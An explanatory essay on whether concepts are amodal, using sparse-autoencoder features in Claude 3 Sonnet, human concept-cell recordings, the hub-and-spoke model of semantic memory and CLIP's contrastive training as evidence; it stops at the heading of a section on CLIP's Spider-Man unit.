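# Multimodal and multilingual features as evidence for amodal concepts in neural networks

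## What it means for a concept to be amodal

Psychologists use the word "concept" for the body of knowledge that a person draws on by default when thinking about a category, such as dogs, bridges or debts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about the form this knowledge takes. Some hold that it is *amodal*, meaning that it is held in an inner code that belongs to no sensory or motor system. Others hold that it consists of the processes of seeing, hearing, touching and acting, reused for thought. For most of the modern debate, the evidence came from reaction times, brain scans and patients with brain damage. Artificial neural networks have added another kind of evidence, because researchers can read and alter the activity inside them. Some of what researchers have found looks very much like an amodal concept.

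*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024, into millions of components and found one that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. This component responds to photographs of the bridge and to English sentences about it. It also responds to the opening sentence of the Japanese Wikipedia article on the bridge and to the Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek versions, and no other component had a higher average activation on any of those sentences. The researchers fitted the decomposition on text alone, so whatever connects the pictures to the words was already in the model.

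People read such a component in three ways. The first is that the network has formed an *amodal symbol* for the bridge, an internal sign that belongs to neither pictures nor text and whose form does not resemble what it stands for. A reader sympathetic to *grounded cognition*, the view that concepts reuse the representations of perception, action and emotion, would instead see a junction where states derived from pictures meet states derived from words, and which has meaning only because of those states. The third, deflationary reading is the *shared-statistics reading*. Photographs of the bridge and sentences about it appear in similar contexts (fog, a bay, San Francisco), so a network under pressure to compress its inputs saves space by using one code for both. On this reading, we can't conclude anything about concepts from the shared code.

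The "shared statistics" and "amodal symbol" readings may both be true of the same component. The first explains where the component came from, while the second describes its format, and a network might well form a symbol by compressing shared statistics. The deflationary reading conflicts with the symbol reading only if it holds that the component reflects nothing more than those statistics.

### Symbols in an inner language

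The amodal view developed alongside the computer. Newell and Simon gave the classic statement of its engineering form, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In this hypothesis, a symbol is a pattern that denotes something else, and a symbol system is a set of symbols together with relations that combine them into larger structures. According to the hypothesis, human thought is the product of such a system, which either neurons or transistors can implement.

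The best-known philosophical version of the idea is the *language of thought*, which Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975. His hypothesis, according to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the brain, at a high level of abstraction, encodes the sentences of a formal language. This language is not English or any other spoken language, since Fodor argued that a child must already have it to learn one, and nobody can observe it by introspection. Only some parts of its sentences count as constituents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the thought that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee, in which "has a toupee" is a constituent but "Trenton has" is not. Pictures have no such privileged parts, since however you cut a photograph of a red dog, each piece still shows part of the scene.

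Fodor also thought that pictures were the wrong medium for thought. A picture of a man climbing a hill could equally show a man sliding down it, and without a description it is neither true nor false. Beliefs are true or false, so they can't consist of mental pictures, according to the argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Fodor still gave images two roles at different periods, which Burnston (2020) identifies in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*: as aids in certain kinds of deliberation, and as something confined to the borders of perception. Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's ally, went further and argued that even what people experience as mental imagery relies on language-like descriptions.

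Suppose a woman sees a dog and thinks of one the next day. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, a critic of the amodal view, describes in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) how this would work on that view. Her visual system first forms a perceptual state. A process called *transduction* then converts part of that state into a symbol in the inner code, DOG, which joins larger structures such as a list of features (animal, four legs, barks). When she thinks of a dog the next day, her mind operates on DOG and its list. She may also picture a dog, but the thinking doesn't require it. DOG is arbitrary, like the word "dog". Similarly, the symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than those for blue and red.

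### Thinking as re-enactment

Barsalou's own theory has no translation step. When the woman looks at the dog, neurons in her visual areas register its shape, colour and movement. She attends to some aspect, such as the muzzle's shape, and the neural activity behind it is recorded in memory. Other records come from the bark, the feel of the coat, the pull of the lead and the fright or pleasure the dog caused, since Barsalou counts bodily sensation and emotion as perceptual too. Records from many dogs combine into a *simulator*, a capacity to re-create partial experiences of dogs, and Barsalou identifies the concept with this simulator. Thinking of a dog the next day means running the simulator, which sketchily re-creates some of the neural activity of seeing the dog, often without any conscious image.

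*Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems* (Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues, 2003) describes *conjunctive neurons* in association areas near the visual areas. These neurons bind visual features that were active at the same time, and later partly reactivate them when nothing is in view. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a related position, often called concept empiricism, in 2002 and treated concepts such as causation and democracy as its hard cases.

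Barsalou has a good argument against the inner language. If the symbol DOG gets its meaning by calling up stored perceptions of dogs, then those perceptions are enough for recognition and understanding, and the symbol is redundant. Amodal theorists answer that something has to stay fixed while the perceptions vary. *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate* (Raia, 2023) describes Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza's version of this reply, in which a dog jumping over a chair and a dog walking under one call up different simulations, but the concept DOG is the same in both.

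Experiments have not settled whether people's concepts are amodal or depend on sensory simulation. People are quicker to confirm that blenders are loud after confirming that leaves rustle, which is also about sound, than after confirming that cranberries are tart, which is about taste. Barsalou and colleagues attribute the delay to switching between senses, and take this as a sign of simulation. Raia reports that Max Louwerse and Louise Connell think "loud" is simply more closely linked in language to "rustling" than to "tart", and that those links alone could produce the delay. Their explanation is an early form of the shared-statistics reading, applied to people instead of neural networks.

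Many researchers take a position between the view that all concepts are modal and the view that all are amodal. *The Amodality of Language* (Martínez Manrique, 2024) describes Guy Dove's *representational pluralism*, in which concrete concepts like DOG are modal and abstract ones like DEMOCRACY are amodal.

Barsalou also considered the hidden codes amodal in a simple neural network that passes signals from an input layer to hidden layers, because training starts from small random values and a different start would give different codes for the same input. But he would count a network as grounded if it used the same units for both perception and thought. Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't fit either description well. Models of its kind also start from random values, but the same stream of activity carries both the photograph of the bridge and the model's later work on it.

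### Four properties under one word

The word "amodal" causes a good deal of confusion. When the neuroscientist Alex Martin informally asked colleagues what they meant by it, they turned out to mean "multimodal", according to *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format* (Haimovici, 2018). The word refers to at least four properties, each of which can occur without the other three.

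A representation can respond to many types of input and still be visual in other respects. On Barsalou's theory, for example, both the sight of a hammer and the word "hammer" activate a visual record of a hammer. That record has a visual format, is stored in a visual area of the brain and represents something visible.

A concept may be amodal in the sense that its format is non-perceptual. For example, a program could attach the code 17 to every red patch in a camera's image. The program takes only images as input and is part of the camera's vision system, and red is a perceptible property, but 17 does not resemble red or any state that red produces in the sensor.

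A representation may lie outside the sensory areas and still be modal. The conjunctive neurons for how a car looks are in an association area, but they respond to visual features, generally stay tuned to one sense, and relate to cars. Barsalou and colleagues call this arrangement "somewhat amodal", which shows how easily a description of where a representation is located turns into a claim about its format.

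Finally, a concept may be about something nobody can perceive. A person who thinks of democracy by picturing a ballot box is using a visual image, acquired by sight and held in visual areas of the brain, to think about something that cannot be seen.

The word "abstract" is also ambiguous, though less so. Martínez Manrique follows Dove in separating *abstraction* from *abstractness*. Abstraction is generalisation. The concept DOG, for example, leaves out breed and colour, and every concept people acquire involves some abstraction. Abstractness is the lack of any perceptual experience to generalise from, as with TRUTH. If a network generalises across photographs of dogs, that is evidence of abstraction but has no bearing on abstractness.

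The Golden Gate component clearly responds to several types of input, and clearly does not represent something imperceptible. A network has no cortex, though a component's depth in the network is a rough counterpart to being inside or outside one. The format of the representation remains an open question. *Modality-general representation* is a useful neutral term for a representation that responds to the same subject through several modalities, whatever its format. A modality here is a kind of input with its own encoding, so photographs and typed text are two modalities, while English and Japanese text are one. Responding to both English and Japanese text therefore shows independence from a particular language, which is a different finding. Whether written words inside a photograph are a second modality is disputed.

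### Tests for a modal format

Philosophers have proposed several tests for format. Haimovici applies three of them to the rough sense of number that lets adults, infants, monkeys, rats and pigeons tell a larger group from a smaller one without counting.

*Input specificity* is the simplest test. A representation is modal if it responds to one sense and amodal if it responds to several. The number sense is amodal by this test, since people estimate the number of tones about as well as the number of dots and can add the two together without slowing down. But the test cannot distinguish an amodal code from one that combines several sensory codes. It also counts nearly every concept as amodal, because nearly every concept has a word and so responds to language plus something else. In Raia's example, reading "3" and seeing three apples can lead to the same neural activity. A grounded theorist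 expects this, but the test counts it as refuting the grounded view. The bridge component's response to photographs and Japanese is the same kind of evidence.

*Isomorphism* is a match in structure, but it is hard to say what should match what. If a modal representation is one that mirrors the thing it represents, then the states of an analog computer count as modal, because they mirror quantities, even though they are not perceptual. So do the symbols of an inner language Prinz imagined, which correspond to the world one to one but are cut off from the senses. The idea is also hard to apply beyond vision, because a smell has no parts laid out in space. Barsalou's original version instead required a match with the perceptual state that produced the concept. Haimovici thinks this is better, but to apply it one must already know which states are perceptual. The number sense counts as modal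 on either version, because in the leading models some quantity in the brain, such as the total activity of a pool of neurons, grows with the number of items.

That brings us back to *location*, which Haimovici considers the clearest of the three tests. On this test, a concept is modal if thinking with it re-uses the systems that serve perception and action. Raia calls this circular, since nobody can sort brain areas into perceptual and non-perceptual without first defining "perceptual". It is also hard to tell which areas hold a concept and which only assist. Edouard Machery grants that perceptual areas are active in conceptual tasks but says that amodal concepts merely offload processing onto them. Markus Kiefer and Friedemann Pulvermüller argue the opposite, that concepts are in the perceptual areas and other areas only assist. Raia finds both claims arbitrary, and it is difficult to see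 what would make either less so. The location test also doesn't clearly classify the number sense. Some of its neurons in macaques behave rather like edge detectors in vision, so it may be a perceptual system in its own right.

*Efficient coding* offers a way to examine the code directly. Sensory systems must send large volumes of highly redundant signals through limited channels, and computational neuroscientists have models of codes that can do this. One could define a modal format as a code of this type. The recordings so far favour neither side, but with this definition each side would at least have to state what it expects to find.

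Raia concludes that whether concepts are modal or amodal is a bad question, because being multimodal comes in degrees (how many senses are involved and how much detail is lost) and most of the evidence fits a moderately grounded theory and a moderately amodal one equally well. Martínez Manrique notes that others want to replace the dichotomy with a graded scale. A visual signal loses detail at every stage from the retina upward but is still visual, and a representation that combines sight and sound may still hold compressed sensory information, so it is unclear at which step it would become amodal. On a graded view, the question is how much of the picture or sentence remains in the bridge component, rather than whether the component is amodal. For a network, that may be the better question, since researchers can measure it.

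According to Barsalou, a true amodal symbol must have an arbitrary relation to what it stands for and must be able to do conceptual work without perceptual support. Martínez Manrique doubts the first condition, since in Fodor's theory lawlike causal links tie each symbol to its object, but keeps the second. The symbol HORSE might be stored in memory in an amodal form and do nothing except trigger perceptual simulations whenever someone uses it, and an amodal symbol of that kind would hardly be worth debating.

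### Looking inside a network

Researchers can come close to removing the perceptual support for a concept in a neural network and seeing what remains, which nobody can do cleanly in a living brain.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a neural network as a set of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit, or *neuron*, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, each feeding the next. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the basic training task is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The dominant design, the *transformer*, keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and updates it at every layer based on the other tokens. Each layer reads from the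 stream and adds its own result, so halfway through the model the stream contains the contributions of all the earlier layers.

The Golden Gate component is a *feature* rather than a single neuron. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, meaning a pattern across many numbers that can be present weakly or strongly. Templeton and colleagues start from the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Single neurons would then respond to many unrelated things. In a random sample of their features, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

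To find features they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small two-layer network that rewrites the residual stream $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input (zero or positive), and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

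where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The largest dictionary had about 33.5 million entries, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

The features found depend partly on the method. The bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary. In the smallest, which has about a million entries, the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel all activate a broader feature for tourist attractions. Rarer subjects generally need a larger dictionary to get their own entries. About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstruction missed up to about a third of the variance in the model's activity. Anthropic's announcement referred to millions of concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*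 (2025) instead uses the neutral word "feature", because many of these units may correspond to concepts but nothing guarantees that all do.

A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge shows that information about the bridge is present in the model. Millière and Buckner require more of a representation. The system must use the information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. Researchers can test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change an activation and observe the effect on the output. When Templeton and colleagues *clamped* the bridge feature, holding it at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour, but not whether it does so in ordinary operation, at a tenth of that strength or less.

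*Activation patching* stays closer to the model's normal operating conditions. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose the model is given a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asked to name the city. If an activation copied from a Japanese sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge changes the answer from Paris to San Francisco, then the model can use information extracted from text in place of information extracted from an image.

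### What each reading predicts

Fodor's and Barsalou's theories are about people and apply only loosely to networks. The shared-statistics reading is the hardest to refute, because everything a network learns comes from statistics. Unlike the other readings, it predicts that performance will drop on inputs that the regularities in the data don't cover.

| Test | Amodal symbol | Grounded cognition | Shared statistics only |
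|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject through two modalities | One code, with little trace of the modality it came through | A common junction, with much of the content in modality-specific activity | Overlap in proportion to how similar the patterns of co-occurrence are |
| Intervention on the shared code | Same effect for pictures and text, even without modality-specific activity | Effect weakens once modality-specific activity is gone | Effect tracks associations and may differ between modalities |
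| New combinations of familiar items | The code keeps its identity and combines by rule | The code shifts with the situation | Success falls as combinations become rarer |
| Training on text alone | Concepts can form in full | Gaps where knowledge depends on perception or action | Whatever the text's regularities carry |
| Separately trained models | No reason for matching codes, which are arbitrary | Closer match between models with the same kinds of input | Closer match as models fit the same regularities better |

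## Brain cells that respond to a face and a name

Neuroscientists argued about what it means for a brain cell to respond to both a face and a name well before anyone looked for similar responses in language models. In 2005, researchers working with epilepsy patients reported single cells that responded to very different photographs of one person and, in a few cases, to the person's written name. Brain-imaging studies found whole regions that respond to the same subject through several senses. Amodal theorists took such findings as support for their view, while grounded theorists accepted the findings but denied that anything about the format of concepts followed from them.

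### Recording from single neurons

Recording from single neurons in a person requires surgery, so researchers depend on people who need surgery anyway. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for about a week to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips can pick up the firing of individual cells. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients over 21 sessions. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

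Patients first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team identified the pictures that had made a cell respond, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in them. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face. A cell counted as responding only if its firing exceeded its resting average by more than five standard deviations.

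The wires picked up 993 *units*, each either one neuron or a few whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each of those responded to fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other pictures in a set of 87. It did not fire for photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

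To score invariance, the team treated each unit as a detector for one person or thing, such as Aniston. A picture counts as a detection when the unit's firing passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more pictures of her but also produces more false alarms. Plotting hits against false alarms for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for one no better than chance. The team calculated the same area for 99 random sets of pictures, and called a unit invariant only if its area was larger than all 99. By this standard, 51 of the 132 units were invariant, with a median area of 0.94, and the Aniston unit had an area of 1.00.

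Photographs of one person share some visual features, so a purely visual process might explain part of this. It is harder for such a process to explain a unit that responds to both a person's photograph and their written name. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. A third unit responded to the words "Sydney Opera", to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, and to photographs of a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for it. This suggests that the unit responded to what the patient believed the building was, although a visual resemblance could have caused both the mistake and the response.

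The researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a subject and its name. It is also disputed whether a written name on a screen is a second modality, since patients see it.

Spoken names avoid that problem, and the same group added them in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two results. One neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another fired for pictures of Saddam Hussein and for his name, written or spoken by a computer, and for nothing else in the experiment. According to National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*, the researchers also used themselves as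 stimuli in place of the celebrities, and concluded that such a response can form within a day or two.

A more recent study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, gives a better idea of how common these cells are. It found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture. Of these very selective units, 86 also responded to the matching written name, and nearly three quarters did not. The paper uses the term *concept cell* only for those 86.

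A cell that responds to both a person's face and their name may respond differently to each. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues tested whether a cell's firing reveals which picture or name of a person the patient has just seen or heard. They could distinguish two pictures of the same person in only a minority of cases, but they could distinguish a picture from a name more often. This counts mildly against the amodal-symbol reading, which predicts that the firing contains little trace of either the particular picture or the modality.

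### Why the discoverers rejected "grandmother cells"

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who cut out the several thousand neurons that represented a patient's mother, then looked for the cells that represented grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the name for a neuron that encodes a single concept. The Halle Berry unit looks like one. A brain full of grandmother cells would fit the amodal view well, because it would have one arbitrary sign for each thing.

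Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that respond to only one person or thing. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things, and in half an hour they could test only a tiny sample of what a patient might recognise. Their best argument is that people can recognise thousands of faces, places and objects, so if each neuron responded to just one of them, a researcher with 90 pictures and a few dozen neurons would rarely find a match. The team found matches in patient after patient, so each neuron probably responds to several things. Neuroscientists call this *sparse coding*: any one item activates a small share of the neurons, and each neuron responds to few items. National Geographic reports Quian Quiroga's guess that perhaps hundreds of neurons, out of billions, respond in this way to a given person.

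When a neuron responds to several things, they are often connected in the patient's experience. The neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) explains that a neuron that fires for one person may start to fire for another after you meet both at the same event. In experiments, neurons can quickly start responding to an item paired with one they already respond to. In about half the cases, the response to the new item came as fast as the response to the original one. The neuron's own tuning had probably changed, because the response should have come later if the new item merely reminded people of the old one.

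This resembles the shared-statistics reading, with one person's life as the data, because neurons come to respond to things that occurred together. But one of Arruda and Quian Quiroga's examples doesn't fit simple co-occurrence. A neuron fired for photographs of Mr. T, for his written name and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone. Stallone appears with Mr. T in *Rocky III* and with Lundgren in *Rocky IV*, so if only co-occurrence mattered, the neuron should respond to him more readily than to Lundgren. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the response to a personal association rather than a general category such as "characters in *Rocky*". But Mr. T and Lundgren both play Rocky's opponents, which is also a category, and it is hard to conclude much from one neuron.

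Other researchers have recently suggested that some of these cells respond to visual similarity rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this suggestion showed each picture only once and counted weak responses, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the cells responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. The objection is weakest for cells that respond to names, since the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face.

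The case of a patient known as H.M. gives a better reason to doubt that these cells contain concepts. Surgeons treated H.M.'s epilepsy by removing tissue from the medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Afterwards H.M. could not form new memories, but did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. If H.M.'s concepts had been in the cells of that region, the operation should have destroyed them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that concept cells serve *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events. On their account, a concept cell acts as a pointer to areas of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, that hold the perceptual detail the cell itself lacks.

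### A hub for general knowledge

General knowledge of what things are, or *semantic memory*, seems to depend on the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobe. In *semantic dementia*, tissue there wastes away on both sides of the brain. Patients gradually lose the meanings of words and the ability to recognise objects, while their grammar, fluency and memory for events remain relatively intact. This is nearly the reverse of H.M.'s condition. In healthy people, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the region make them worse at tasks about meaning but don't affect their other abilities, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga report.

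According to Raia, these patients may lose their knowledge of some animals or tools and keep their knowledge of others. When they lose a concept, they lose all of it, so someone who has lost DOG no longer knows what dogs look like, how they sound or what they do, but may still know all this about related animals.

The *hub-and-spoke model* explains the pattern. The spokes are brain areas for vision, hearing, movement and language, and each stores part of what a person knows. Visual areas store an apple's appearance, for example, while areas for movement and touch store what it is like to grasp and eat one. A hub in the anterior temporal lobe joins these parts into one concept. Damage to a spoke should therefore remove one kind of property from many concepts, while damage to the hub should remove every property of the concepts it affects.

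A hub can also sort things in a way that no single spoke can. *The Neuroanatomical, Neurophysiological and Psychological Basis of Memory* quotes the neuroscientists Binder and Desai, who point out that a pear looks rather like a light bulb and nothing like a pineapple. A system that sorted by appearance alone would group the pear with the light bulb, while one that combines appearance with taste and use can group it with the pineapple.

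### From a shared region to an amodal concept

Supporters of the model often call the hub amodal. Machery (2016) argues for this label in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*. If thinking about dogs means re-enacting how they look, sound and feel, brain activity should spread across the areas for those senses. If the activity is instead concentrated in one area that is not clearly perceptual, the concept is probably amodal.

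Machery makes a similar argument from brain damage. He thinks that if concepts were spread across the senses, semantic dementia should remove one type of knowledge, such as visual knowledge, and leave knowledge of sounds and smells intact. Instead, patients lose whole concepts. He also cites a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds, which responds to both stories and drawings and works similarly in people born blind. Some patients with brain damage can no longer use certain tools but still recognise them, which would be odd if the concept of a hammer consisted partly of the movements of hammering.

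According to Machery's *offloading hypothesis*, perceptual and motor areas are active during thought because the conceptual system relies on perception for part of a task when it lacks some detail or when perception is faster. People solving equations, for example, use simple visual cues in how the equation is written. Machery thinks that vision is helping with arithmetic in such cases, which gives no reason to think that number concepts are visual.

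Raia describes an objection from Haimovici. Machery defines concepts as the knowledge people use by default, so if people regularly use perceptual records for conceptual tasks, those records seem to count as concepts. Machery could answer that people retrieve amodal knowledge by default and perceptual knowledge only when the situation requires it. Raia says this may be true but needs evidence.

Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, at the step from a shared region to an amodal symbol. In the brain-imaging studies he has in mind, people hear the word "dog" and see a picture of a dog, and researchers conclude that areas carrying information about dogs in both cases contain amodal symbols. But the word and the picture might both activate a record of how dogs move, in an area for visual motion. That area would respond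 to both, though its record would still be visual. He suggests that the patients who recognise tools they can't use may rely on what the tools look like.

Machery concedes that his evidence about the number sense fits a perceptual system that serves several senses as well as it fits an amodal one. He objects that grounded theories used to be simpler than amodal ones, but lose this advantage once they need multimodal systems that imitate amodal ones. Raia replies that neither type of system is simpler by default. That seems right, so simplicity can't settle the question for either side.

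### Pointers and compressed summaries

Grounded theorists have their own account of what a hub does. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the brain has *convergence zones*, which record which fragments of perception occurred together and can re-activate them in the areas where they first arose. When you hear a bark, for example, a convergence zone partly re-activates the look and feel of a dog. One would expect such a zone to contain neurons that respond to both a face and a name.

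According to Raia, Kiefer and Pulvermüller, who place concepts in the perceptual areas, think the anterior temporal lobe stabilises the activity of those areas. They explain semantic dementia as the loss of this hub, which can remove every aspect of a concept at once. This weakens Machery's argument from the disease, because his prediction depends on a grounded theory having no such hub. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's pointers work much like Damasio's zones, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga assign the pointers to memory for events.

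Jeffrey Binder's *In defense of abstract conceptual representations* (2016) proposes that convergence zones contain abstract representations of their own, which lie between pure pointers and amodal symbols. In Barsalou's description of these zones, some neurons combine signals from several senses, and zones higher in a hierarchy combine the results further. Binder calls the product a *cross-modal conjunctive representation*. It is abstract because it leaves out most of the detail, but it is not arbitrary, because it keeps some information about its inputs. The pattern for PEAR should therefore be closer to the pattern for PINEAPPLE than to the pattern for LIGHT BULB, which there would be no reason to expect if the representations were arbitrary symbols.

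Barsalou accepts representations of this kind. He compares them to statistical methods that summarise many measurements with a few new dimensions, and notes that many neural networks store knowledge similarly. He also cites imaging studies where association areas throughout the brain tracked the sensory content of concepts, as compressed summaries should. Binder allows that repeated compression could sometimes produce amodal symbols. If so, there may be no sharp line between a very compressed summary and a symbol.

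### What a cell re-activates

A neuron that responds to a face and a name could be part of an amodal symbol, a pointer or a compressed summary, so the range of inputs it responds to does not determine its format. Researchers often don't need to know the format. For example, they can build *decoders*, programs that work out from brain activity what a person is seeing or reading about, without knowing it. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes decoders that work for both pictures and words, and explicitly leaves open whether the patterns they use are amodal. Researchers later compared concept cells with units in CLIP, a neural network that learns from images and captions, and the format of those units is also uncertain.

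What the cell activates next is more informative. If the cell is a pointer, perceptual areas must become active before the person can make much use of the concept, whereas if it is part of an amodal symbol, their activity is optional. Observing that activity isn't enough to decide between the two, because Mahon (2015) holds that concepts are amodal and that thinking with them activates sensory and motor systems anyway. Researchers have to disrupt the activity and test whether the person becomes worse at using the concept.

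In the evidence Raia reviews, patients with damage to the auditory cortex have trouble with concepts related to sound, and patients with Parkinson's disease or motor neuron disease have trouble with action words. Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex can also disrupt the processing of meaning. However, Binder and Desai observe that the deficits after such damage tend to be subtle. This best fits an intermediate view like Binder's, because one would expect severe deficits if concepts consisted entirely of re-enactment and none if they did not need perception at all. Mahon can still reply that the disruption spreads from the motor areas back to an amodal concept.

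*Experience transforms crossmodal object representations in the anterior temporal lobes* distinguishes brain areas that receive both visual and sound information from areas that encode the combination. The hippocampus, where many concept cells are, responded to both visual and sound features, but the study found no sign of a code for the combination that differed from the separate features. At least for newly learned objects, the hippocampus therefore looks more like a place where sights and sounds meet than one that holds a symbol for the object.

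The anterior temporal lobe remains the best candidate for an amodal region. *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing* found multimodal areas in the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes, but no effects specific to one modality in the anterior temporal lobe, and suggests that this region might be amodal. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite sharper imaging that shows a gradient instead, with perceptual features towards the back of the region and abstract, multimodal concepts towards the front. Single-neuron recordings could help show how much sensory information remains at the front, but so far very few exist from this part of the human brain.

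## Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and written words

CLIP is a neural network from OpenAI that learns from pictures and their captions. In 2021, researchers found a unit in it that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider", much as some human brain cells respond to both a person's face and their name. Other researchers have since analyzed CLIP in several ways, and the unit now looks less like a single concept than it did at first.

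### How CLIP learns

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks trained together. The *image encoder* turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the *text encoder* does the same for a sentence. Both embeddings have the same number of entries (512 in one common version), so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

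In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. They first had a network predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people write very different things about similar pictures. The network learned much more efficiently when it only had to match each picture with its caption.

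Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ set to 32,768. There are $N \times N$ ways to combine a picture with a caption, and only $N$ of them are real. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the picture-to-caption half of the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j / \tau)}$$

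Here $x_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $y_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which CLIP also learns and which ended up at 0.01. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for picture $i$. The other half of the loss does the same for each caption, with the sum running over pictures. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

Suppose a batch has only three pairs, with these invented similarities:

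| | "Bridge in fog" | "My dog" | "Pizza night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a bridge | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Photo of a pizza | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Every picture is closest to its own caption, but the margin for the bridge is small. Its similarity is 0.30 to its own caption, 0.28 to "My dog" and 0.27 to the pizza caption. Dividing by 0.01 turns the difference of 0.02 into 2, so the right caption is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the dog caption. It is about 20 times as likely as the pizza caption. Its probability is therefore 84 per cent, which gives a loss of $-\log 0.84$, or about 0.17. The other two pictures each have a loss of less than 0.001. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the 0.30 and lower the 0.28 and 0.27.

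This loss rewards the image encoder for picking up anything in a picture that helps tell its caption from thousands of others, including any visible words. A picture only has to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions, so the picture and its caption don't need to have the same embedding. If you subtract 0.1 from all nine similarities in the table, for example, the loss stays the same, because the top and bottom of every fraction shrink by the same factor.

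CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was not trained to classify. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the caption closest to the picture. Radford and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, even though CLIP had used none of them.

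### The Spider-Man unit

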